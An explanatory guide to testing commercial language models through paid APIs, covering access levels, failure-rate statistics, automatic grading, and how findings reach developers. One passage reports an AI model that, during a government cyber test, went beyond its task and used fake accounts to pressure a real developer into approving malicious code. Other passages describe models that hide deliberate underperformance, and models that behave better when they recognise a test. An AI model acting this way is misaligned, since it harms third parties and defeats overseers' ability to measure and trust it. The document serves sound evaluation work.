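# Testing AI Models Through Paid API Access, and How Outside Findings Change Them

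## What is API-only testing, and who does it?

API-only testing means examining a commercial language model only by sending it text and reading its replies. An API (application programming interface) lets one piece of software send requests to another. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models on their own servers and sell access through an API, usually charging by the amount of text. A university group or a newspaper can therefore open an account and test a model that a bank uses in its customer service, but it can't inspect the model's internal workings or repair it.

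Much of this testing looks for harm, but testers cannot repair the model themselves. Even if a tester proves that a model gives dangerous medical advice, the model will keep giving it until someone with control over the model acts. The developer is the company that trains the model and has that control. A deployer is an organisation that builds a service on the developer's hosted model; one that provides such a system is a "downstream provider" under EU law. A tester is anyone outside the developer who examines how the model behaves, so a deployer can also be a tester.

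### From request to reply

A clinic's website might have an assistant that runs on a hosted model. A patient types that they forgot last night's blood-pressure tablet and asks whether to take two today. Before sending the question to the model, the clinic's software puts a system prompt in front of it. This is a set of standing instructions that the patient does not see. In this case, they tell the model never to recommend a change of dose and to pass anything urgent to a nurse.

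The whole package goes to the developer's servers, which check the clinic's account and direct the request to the model. An input filter may screen it on the way. Filters are additional components around the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes their job as detecting and blocking harmful content in the model's inputs or outputs. If the request gets through, the model produces a reply one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of a word. The model usually chooses each token with some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. An output filter may then screen the reply before it returns to the clinic. If all goes well, the patient reads that they should not double up and that a pharmacist can advise them.

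OpenAI charges separately for input and output tokens. For one of its larger models, the *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the system prompt and question total 500 tokens and the answer is 200 tokens, the clinic pays half a cent for the input and one cent for the output, or 1.5 cents in total.

The clinic sees only the two ends of this path. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divided the path into nine layers, from input handling to output display, and sorted them by what an outsider can do about each. An API customer writes the system prompt and can adjust some settings, such as how randomly the model chooses words. The customer cannot observe how the company schedules and batches requests, or confirm exactly which version of the model a given name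 refers to.

### Weights, post-training and safeguards

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and a weight is the strength of one connection between them. Large models have many billions of weights, which together determine how the model responds to any input. Training a model means adjusting its weights.

Developers first pre-train a model for weeks or months, running enormous quantities of text through the network. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. In post-training, the developer refines that behaviour, and might train the model further on examples of good answers, or have people compare its outputs and adjust the weights toward the kind they prefer. This stage heavily influences whether the clinic's assistant declines to name a dose and how it treats a patient who sounds desperate. According to the *International AI Safety Report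 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. An outside finding that changes the weights has to enter this cycle of training and testing.

A safeguard is any protection against harmful use or output. Some safeguards are in the model's weights, such as refusals of certain requests learned in post-training. Others, such as filters, are separate from the model, so a developer can change them without retraining it. After a complaint, a new filter may block a bad answer that the model itself would still give.

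Companies release models as either open-weight or closed-weight. Anybody can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through its API, and only the developer can change its weights. OpenAI has offered a partial exception by letting customers pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This gives the customer a separate version and doesn't change the model for anyone else. OpenAI is now winding the service down. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost the option in May 2026, and remaining customers can start no new training jobs from January 6, 2027. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning.

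Developers also replace their models often, which makes tests harder to repeat. Testers can partly avoid this problem by using a snapshot, a dated version of a model that the developer promises to keep unchanged until retiring it. A tester who names a snapshot in each request can expect to test the same model next month, unless the developer has retired it by then. For example, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would shut down the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on December 11.

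### Four kinds of access

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on what access the developer gives them. The usual terms for types of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI and adds a new category, "outside-the-box". In the table, an "attack" is an input or procedure designed to make the model fail.

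| Access | What the tester has | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Run standard test sets, write attacks by hand, run automated attacks that need only queries |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each choice of word | Use those signals to guide attacks |
| White-box | The weights, the values inside the network as it runs, and freedom to fine-tune | Run stronger and more efficient attacks, study internal mechanisms, train the model to bring out dormant abilities |
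| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results, technical help from the developer | Examine how the developer built and tested the model, and aim new tests better |

Black-, grey- and white-box access are increasing levels of access to a model, and each includes what the lower levels allow. Outside-the-box access is separate. Someone with only a developer's documentation can check its methods and data but cannot query the model, while someone with the full weights may not know what the company's own tests found. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model remotely but cannot copy it.

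Ordinary paid API use is black-box access, though some APIs have also returned word probabilities with the text, which is a grey-box signal. Writers disagree about how to classify fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. This disagreement affects fewer paying customers now that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessment relies on public information and publicly accessible products, so black-box testing is also the most common kind.

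Black-box access is sometimes enough. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on technology policy, said that the access required depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough for a researcher asking whether an application produces unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. Commenters told the agency that judging the damage a malicious user could do with an advanced model may take much more access, and one cited the New York Federal Reserve, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city.

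### Who tests, and what each wants to know

Academics mostly want results that generalise. Wang and colleagues, at Stanford University, ran nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) five times on seven chatbot systems to find out whether API scores predict what people get in the chat window. Others study a single kind of harm. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight behaviours in conversations related to delusion, including how often the model referred the user to help.

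Journalists tend to begin with people who may have been harmed, and they need findings that hold up if they are denied. In a well-known case that predates today's chatbots, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and argued that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. As Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, the tool's developer replied that it met a different definition of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. More data of the same kind would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were measuring different things. A developer can respond in the same way to testers who have not defined failure in advance.

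Consumer and child-safety groups usually test a particular product with a particular kind of customer in mind. They might ask whether a chatbot that a thirteen-year-old can open will discuss methods of self-harm, or whether its advice about a refund is correct. An average score over thousands of benchmark questions is of little use to them. A few realistic, carefully recorded conversations can show that a failure is possible, though not how common it is.

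Government auditors and regulators want to know whether a system meets a legal duty. Published accounts differ on how much access these officials have. Vadlamani and colleagues say regulators typically have grey-box or white-box access, including system documentation and logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, treat an outside regulator as the standard example of an investigator who can see only a system's inputs and outputs. Timing probably explains much of the difference. The law may eventually entitle a regulator to documents, but an official who arrives after an incident starts with only the system's visible behavior and has to request the rest.

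Deployers have the narrowest question. They need to know only whether the model does their particular job safely with their instructions. A clinic cares about missed tablets, and a debt charity cares about a caller who mentions suicide halfway through a question about rent. Deployers also have records of real conversations with the people they serve, which no academic has. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can review its logs, its system prompt and the documents the assistant consulted, and can replay parts of what happened, but it cannot inspect the model. The developer can check whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. The regulator sees only the harmful outputs, so its conclusion is much less certain.

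Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the firm's position "grey-box" because it has the logs and the prompts. By Casper and colleagues' older definition, the firm has black-box access to the model, plus good records of its own. The older definition is the better guide to what a deployer can find out about a model, since logs reveal nothing directly about the weights. But having the logs and prompts is a real advantage, and the forensic term reflects that. Dehghantanha and Homayoun judge the deployer's position to be the most common one in practice and the one from which people most often first detect incidents.

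### The API and the app

Most people open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a browser or on a phone and never use an API. Testers can use the apps too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The app may also add the developer's hidden system prompt and draw on the user's earlier conversations. Through the API, the tester supplies the instructions and conversation history.

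Researchers often prefer the API because it gives them more control and lets them send far more queries. When Wang and colleagues automated their queries to the chat apps, they sent no more than 150 every three hours to respect the companies' limits. The lowest API tier that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra allows 5,000 requests a minute. But Wang and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues both found that results from the API do not always match the app. Which one to test depends on whose experience is in question. The clinic's patients reach the model through the API, so the clinic should test there, with its own system prompt in place, while a group worried about teenagers at home has to test the app.

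### From a finding to a changed model

Suppose the clinic's assistant tells a patient to take two tablets. Six things have to happen for that answer to lead to a better model.

Somebody has to *observe* the failure, in this case a nurse reading the logs. Such evidence, from real use or realistic testing, is called a field finding. The clinic then has to *establish* the failure, because one bad reply shows that it can occur but not whether it was a fluke. The clinic words the question in twenty ways, sends each version ten times to the same model snapshot, and counts how many of the 200 replies recommend a double dose. Next, it has to *report* the result to the developer. A good flaw report describes the harm that could follow and includes what an engineer needs to reproduce the problem: the model version, the settings, and the exact text sent and received.

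Staff at the developer then *triage* the clinic's finding, which means deciding whether the problem is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. They may *change* the model's weights through new post-training, change a filter, or change nothing. Meanwhile, the clinic can tighten its system prompt, which may well protect its own patients but won't help other clinics that use the same model.

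The last step, *retesting*, is again the clinic's job, because being told that a problem is fixed is not evidence of how the model now behaves. The clinic resends its 200 queries and compares the counts. If the fix came in a new model, the clinic also has to recheck everything else the assistant does, since the training that corrected the advice about tablets may have changed other answers too.

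## What can a tester establish by sending queries alone?

A tester needs only one confirmed case to prove that a behaviour can occur, such as the clinic's model recommending a double dose. By counting bad replies, a tester can also estimate how often the behaviour occurs and whether it is more common in one model than another, though always with a margin of error. No number of queries can prove that it never occurs.

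Suppose a health charity wants to use a hosted model as an assistant on its website. Staff first write down what counts as a harmful reply, such as naming a dose or telling someone with urgent symptoms to wait. They then run 500 test conversations with one snapshot of the model and the system prompt they plan to use. Two nurses read every transcript and confirm 6 harmful replies, each in a different conversation. The charity counts each conversation as one trial, however long it is, because a model's later replies depend on its earlier ones.

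Those six transcripts show that the model can give harmful advice under the charity's instructions. The developer may dispute the charity's definition of harm or say that a newer model does better, but neither objection changes how this snapshot responded.

### How often does it happen?

Six in 500 is 1.2%. Another 500 conversations might have produced three harmful replies, or ten, so the charity should also report a range. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.6%. If the true rate were at the upper end, a result of six or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, six or more would be equally rare. If the charity expects 100,000 conversations a year, its best estimate is 1,200 harmful ones, but anything from roughly 400 to 2,600 fits the evidence.

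The charity would need about four times as many conversations to halve the width of this range. If it ran 2,000 and the nurses found 24 harmful replies, the estimate would still be 1.2%, and the range would be about 0.8% to 1.8%.

### What if nothing goes wrong?

Suppose instead that the nurses had found no harmful replies at all. The charity could not conclude that the rate is zero. If the model gives a harmful reply in a share p of conversations, the chance that one conversation passes without harm is 1 − p. The chance that n independent conversations all pass is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

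1 − (1 − p)^n

If all n test conversations are clean, the highest rate p of harmful conversations that fits the result at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 500 clean conversations, the charity can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%, which could still mean up to about 600 harmful conversations a year.

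A test of this size will usually miss rarer failures. If the model fails once in 10,000 conversations, the charity has about a 5% chance of seeing a failure in 500. For a 95% chance, it would need about 30,000 conversations.

| Conversations, all harmless | Highest rate that still fits (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
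| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

The figures in the middle column shrink but never reach zero, so queries cannot prove that a behaviour never occurs. Even tiny rates matter for a popular model. A model that gives a harmful reply once in a million queries and answers a million queries a day will give one harmful reply a day on average, and people now send language models billions of queries daily.

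There is good evidence that models have failures this rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open-weight models on 313 plainly harmful requests from a standard test set, without using any tricks to get around refusals. Each model replied to each request once, always choosing its most probable next token, and then 10,000 times with the usual randomness switched on. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on the single try, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A tester who sends each request once would therefore miss many requests that sometimes get a harmful answer.

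### Is one model worse than another?

The charity might also try a second model on the same 500 conversations and find 2 harmful replies, compared with 6 from the first. This would be weak evidence that the second model is safer, because if the two models were equally harmful, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 1.2% and 0.4%, the charity would need roughly 2,000 conversations with each model. The same arithmetic applies when a tester compares one model before and after a claimed fix.

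A ranking of models can also depend on how many times the tester sends each request. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B when each model had only a few tries per request. After about 1,000 tries per request, the order reversed. Both rankings are valid, and which one is more useful depends on how people will use the model. A charity whose users each ask once cares most about the typical reply, while someone worried about a user who regenerates replies many times should care about the rare one.

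### Errors in automatic grading

Two nurses can read 500 transcripts but not 30,000, so testers who need large samples usually rely on an automatic grader, often another language model instructed to decide whether a reply is harmful. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of harmful replies it flags, and specificity, the share of harmless replies it doesn't flag.

A grader with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity sounds good enough for most purposes. If 1.2% of the charity's conversations are truly harmful, this is what the charity should expect from it on average:

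| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.7 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Harmless | 9.9 | 484.1 | 494 |
| Total | 15.6 | 484.4 | 500 |

The grader flags about 3.1% of conversations, more than two and a half times the true rate, and nearly two-thirds of its flags are false. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by more than 80 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more false flags than correct ones. Even if the model never gave a harmful reply, the grader would flag about ten of the 500 conversations.

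This also makes the difference between models look smaller. If the second model's true rate is 0.4%, a third of the first model's, the same grader will flag about 2.4% of its conversations, compared with 3.1% for the first.

In principle, the charity can correct for the grader's errors with a little algebra:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.031 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.2%. But the correction works only if the charity knows the specificity very precisely. With the same flags, the estimated true rate would have been about 0.1% if the charity had assumed a specificity of 97% instead of 98%, and about 2.3% if it had assumed 99%. To measure specificity, people have to grade a batch of harmless replies by hand, and even 500 replies would leave an uncertainty of more than one percentage point either way.

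When harm is rare, the grader usually works better as a first filter. The nurses read the 15 or 16 flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms, then read a random sample of the rest to see what the grader missed. Even this becomes laborious when failures are very rare. If one in 10,000 conversations contains a harmful reply, the nurses would have to read about 600 false alarms to find the three harmful replies in 30,000 conversations.

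Angell and colleagues also used an automatic grader for their 10,000-reply experiment, which is a reason for some caution about the size of their figures. If one flag in 10,000 replies is enough to count a request as unsafe, the grader has 10,000 chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly flagged an average of one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as unsafe even if every reply were harmless. The 17.9% figure for Olmo suggests that the real grader made such mistakes much less often, at least on Olmo's replies. The finding that repeated tries uncover more failures is more reliable than the exact percentages.

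### Why the choice of prompts matters

All the formulas so far assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Test sets often break this assumption. Writing 500 realistic conversations is hard work, so the charity's staff might write 50 scenarios and reword each one ten ways. If the model misunderstands a particular question about insulin, it may well fail on six of the ten wordings. The charity would then have 6 failures in 500, as before, but all six would come from the same misunderstanding in one scenario.

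Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they interview several people from each household. They estimate how many independent trials a clustered sample is worth by using this formula:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of conversations, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a cluster are. ρ is 0 if rewordings of the same scenario are no more alike than unrelated conversations, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With ten wordings per scenario and a ρ of 0.2, the charity's 500 conversations provide about as much information as 179 independent ones. If all 500 were harmless, the highest rate of harmful conversations consistent with that result would be about 1.7%, instead of the 0.6% for 500 independent conversations. If ρ were 1, the charity would have only 50 independent trials, and the limit would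 be about 6%.

Rewording a request is still a useful test. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A tester who sends one wording 10,000 times gets a very precise rate of harmful replies for that wording but may be badly wrong about the next one. The clinic could use its twenty wordings of the missed-tablet question to check whether a single failure was a fluke, but not to estimate how often the assistant harms patients in general.

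The best way to estimate a general rate is to draw each conversation separately and at random from real users' conversations. The trials are then independent, and their average estimates the rate that users will experience. The charity is well placed to do this if it already answers questions by phone or email and can use its records without exposing anyone's private details.

Testers often prefer to concentrate on dangerous topics, which is sensible as long as they adjust for it afterwards. Suppose half of the charity's 500 conversations were about medicines and all 6 harmful replies came from that half. The rate for questions about medicines would be 6 in 250, or 2.4%. If such questions make up only 10% of what real users ask, and the model is harmless on everything else, the overall rate would be 0.24%, a fifth of the raw figure. But the charity can't be sure that the model is harmless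 on other topics. By the rule of three, the rate there could still be as high as 1.2% even though none of the 250 conversations produced a harmful reply.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the staff write polite, complete questions but real users send fragments, the test may miss the conversations in which the model fails. Adding more of the same polite questions would only make the charity more confident in a wrong estimate.

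### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

The arithmetic above treats each reply as either harmful or harmless. But two prompts that have drawn only harmless replies so far may have very different chances of drawing a harmful one, such as 1 in 50 and 1 in 5 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used these differences to predict failures in large-scale use from a much smaller test.

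Their starting point is what they call a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that prompt will contain the behaviour in question. If users send n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the charity's formula with a different p for each prompt. A few prompts with high probabilities often account for most of the risk, so the forecaster mainly needs to know how high those probabilities will be. The worst prompt in a test of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-1,000 prompt. When 100,000 people write in, somebody will probably send a one-in-100,000 prompt, which is likely to be worse.

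To estimate how much worse results could get in real use, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to plan for floods bigger than any on record, gives reason to expect the highest scores to fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The team fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

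One test of this forecasting method used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. Across all test sizes, the forecast for the worst prompt fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and this rose to 86% for misuse forecasts that went from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method guessed too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can sometimes still judge from such a forecast whether a failure is likely to appear in the first week or perhaps never.

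The forecasts have three limits for outside testers. They rest on only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. They assume that test prompts come from the same population as real ones, which is also the charity's problem. And they cover only people who send prompts without learning from the replies, not attackers who adapt after each refusal.

Testers who see only replies also need far more queries. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probabilities of particular words directly from the model, which takes one calculation per prompt. Without that access, a tester would have to estimate each elicitation probability by sending the same prompt repeatedly. At 10,000 replies per prompt, a 900-prompt test would take nine million replies.

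Angell and colleagues have since reduced the number of replies needed. They alter the model's internal signals to create a version that gives harmful answers much more often, collect replies from this unsafe version, and discount each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For instance, if 50 of 500 replies are harmful and the original was 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimated rate for the original is 50/500 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. In the team's tests, this method, which statisticians call importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The team also used the estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they had not tested.

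The charity cannot use this method because it needs white-box access, which paying API customers do not have. The best current methods for estimating rare failures are therefore mostly available to developers, evaluators to whom developers give that access, and anyone studying open-weight models. Other testers have to send more queries or accept that they will miss rare failures.

### The US government's covert tests

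On November 18, 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, released *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, which reports the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The report is a useful example of how much a very small test can establish.

With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It selected the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It labeled each platform with a random letter, so readers cannot tell which company's product produced which result. Investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

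All four platforms produced attack plans in less than 12 hours. The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them each time. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that they were viable. The plans did contain mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that one plan had roads in the wrong places and that high walls would have made the targets in another hard to see.

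GAO's summary refers to "platforms" and "accounts" without specifying whether the investigators used the chat apps or the API. The product names suggest the apps, but API customers also have accounts that a company can suspend. Either way, the investigators obtained the plans by sending prompts and reading replies. Which one they used still matters to anyone who wants to repeat the work, because apps and APIs often behave differently.

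The tests are strong evidence that each of the four platforms could produce such a plan in spring 2026, but very weak evidence of how often they would. One success in one attempt is consistent with any true success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. Each attempt was also a long session by people who kept going after the platform refused, so even an exact rate would describe persistent investigators, not ordinary users. The results can't be used to rank the companies either, because GAO concealed their names and gave each platform only one of two different tasks. If one platform had refused throughout, that would have been weak evidence of safety, because a single failed attempt is consistent with a true success rate as high as 95%.

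For deliberate misuse, though, knowing that something can happen may be enough to justify concern. The charity needs to know how often bad advice occurs because its users aren't trying to get it. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one good plan. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

It is harder to judge how much the chatbots would help an attacker. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise take. To measure the time saved, investigators would have to give the same task to two similar groups of people, one with a chatbot and one without, and compare how long each took.

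GAO's findings are harder to check because it withheld specific results and model details to prevent misuse, though it shared findings with companies that asked. Anthropic told GAO that it took the finding seriously but could not verify it, and Google replied that the tests had used earlier models. An outside researcher can't resolve either point without knowing the exact models and prompts. GAO had a good reason to withhold them, but the public has to rely on GAO's own checks as a result.

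A larger investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, allows somewhat more comparison. *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (SOFX, 2026) reports that testers posed as teenagers planning violent attacks and ran hundreds of tests on ten chatbots, eight of which gave them usable help. With repeated tests on each chatbot, testers can estimate failure rates and compare products on similar requests. But each chatbot received only dozens of tests, and one that refused in all of, say, 30 tests could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

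## What stays hidden from a tester who can only send queries?

Suppose a hosted model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The model may lack the information, it may have the information but have been trained to refuse during post-training, or it may have written an answer that a filter blocked. A tester who sees only the refusal often can't tell which of these happened, even after repeating the request many times.

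Whether this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. The charity with the website assistant mainly needs to know what its users will see. A government worried about biological weapons needs to know what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal.

### The dispute over black-box audits

In their 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues gave five reasons why black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine*, a February 2024 post on the blog mathbabe.

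Casper and colleagues first point out that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Testers have to use rules of thumb to choose what to try, and such tests have missed jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). O'Neil replies that her audits use historical records instead of invented inputs. She collects all the records she can get from the company using the algorithm and checks how it treated real people. This works well for a lending or hiring algorithm, but most API testers have no records of other people's conversations. Deployers have their own records, and regulators can sometimes demand them. Even complete records cover only past use, so they won't show a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

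A black-box tester also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and can offer the developer little help beyond a set of bad examples to train on. Casper and colleagues warn that such training may leave the underlying problem in place or create new ones. O'Neil accepts both limitations but doesn't see them as flaws. She thinks an auditor should determine whether something is going wrong, for instance whether an algorithm treats Black patients badly, and somebody else should find the faulty part. She adds that an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only fixable ones.

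Casper and colleagues also object that explanations based on outputs alone are unreliable. When asked to justify a decision, language models tend to give reasons that don't match how they reached it. O'Neil agrees, and says auditors should stop trying to explain how an algorithm "thinks" and test whether it hurts people.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether test results can mislead. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the tests can change only the answers they check. O'Neil says that an auditor need not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests. Who is right depends on how closely future cases will resemble the tested ones. A bank's algorithm keeps processing similar loan applications, so repeated testing may be enough. People ask a general-purpose language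 model new kinds of questions every day, and a flaw in its reasoning may first show up in a question that no test included.

O'Neil's case mostly holds for harm to ordinary users. If nurses find harmful advice in 6 of 500 realistic conversations, the charity can decide not to use the model without understanding its internal workings. The criticism about inputs still applies, because the charity may have tested the wrong questions.

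Casper and colleagues have the better argument about dangerous capabilities. Auditors have no records of people using a model to build biological weapons, so a tester has to draw the ability out of the model deliberately. If the tester fails, the model may still have the ability, and the tester may have lacked the skill or access to find it.

### What safeguards hide

Imagine two models that each give harmful answers to 0.2% of dangerous requests sent through the API. The first model would give harmful answers to 20% of them without its filter, which catches 99 in every 100 of those answers. The second model has no filter and rarely gives a harmful answer. The tester measures the same rate for both. If an attacker finds a way to word requests so that the filter misses the harmful answers, the first model's rate rises to 20%, while the second model's stays at 0.2%.

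Sometimes a label from the API or standard wording in the reply suggests that a filter blocked the original reply, but the tester still can't read the blocked text.

Some people can use a model without having to defeat its safeguards. A developer's own staff may work with unprotected versions, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filters. To let evaluators study such cases, a developer can switch off the filters for them or provide a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training to refuse harmful requests, but paying customers get neither. As Charnock and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the protections on a released product can obscure the limits of what the model can do, and caps on requests may prevent testers from collecting enough data.

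Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. An ordinary customer could not have run the same test on a general-release model, because the safeguards would have been on.

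The charity, by contrast, wants to test the model with its safeguards on, including the filter, because its users will always use it that way. A test of the unprotected version would exaggerate the harm they face.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The clinic from the first section can partly investigate its double-dose problem. It can resend its 200 queries without its system prompt, and if the bad advice disappears, something in the prompt probably caused it. It can also lower the randomness setting, where the API allows it, or change the name of the drug.

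If the bad advice continues, the clinic cannot tell which of several explanations is right. The model may have learned the advice from bad web pages during pre-training. People comparing answers in post-training may have preferred confident replies to cautious ones. Or a filter meant to remove dosing instructions may have deleted the sentence that told the patient not to take two tablets. Each problem needs a different fix, and the developer would have to check its training data, post-training records or filter logs to find the right one.

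Researchers with access to training data have found problems that no set of queries could have located. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful and sexual material others had overlooked, including some related to child abuse. A tester might have noticed that a model trained on such data produced offensive output, but could not have told its developer which files to remove.

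O'Neil is right that the clinic can report the failure without knowing any of this. The cause matters once the developer says it has fixed the problem. If the developer trained the model on the clinic's twenty wordings, the model may pass all twenty and still fail on the next patient's wording. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor can judge a repair better with the training examples used to make it and the model's old and new weights. The clinic's best substitute is to keep some wordings secret and use them only in the retest.

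### Reasoning that the tester can't read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can show a tester things that the final reply leaves out. If a model gets a difficult chemistry question wrong, its chain of thought might show a real attempt that failed, or it might contain the right answer followed by a decision to withhold it. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators can use chains of thought to distinguish a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability, and to spot dangerous patterns of reasoning.

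Commercial APIs often return only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it. A summary can omit a sentence that an investigator needs. Evaluators working with developers have seen more of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought.

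Raw reasoning is still imperfect evidence. The explanations models give when asked often don't match how they reached a decision, so a chain of thought may also leave out something that influenced the answer. A plan to deceive in the chain of thought is an important finding, but an evaluator can't rule out deception just because nothing suspicious appears there.

### Models that recognise a test

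A model may behave differently when it has signs that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Test conversations often contain these signs, such as an oddly tidy scenario or a too-convenient chance to misbehave.

The effect on a measured failure rate is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the true rate of harmful replies is p, and the model recognises a share r of the test conversations and always behaves well in those. If the conversations it recognises are otherwise no different from the rest, the tester will measure:

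p × (1 − r)

If the true rate is 1.2% and the model recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate will be about 0.24%. The charity would expect to find about one harmful conversation in 500 tests, while real users would have had six in the same number of conversations.

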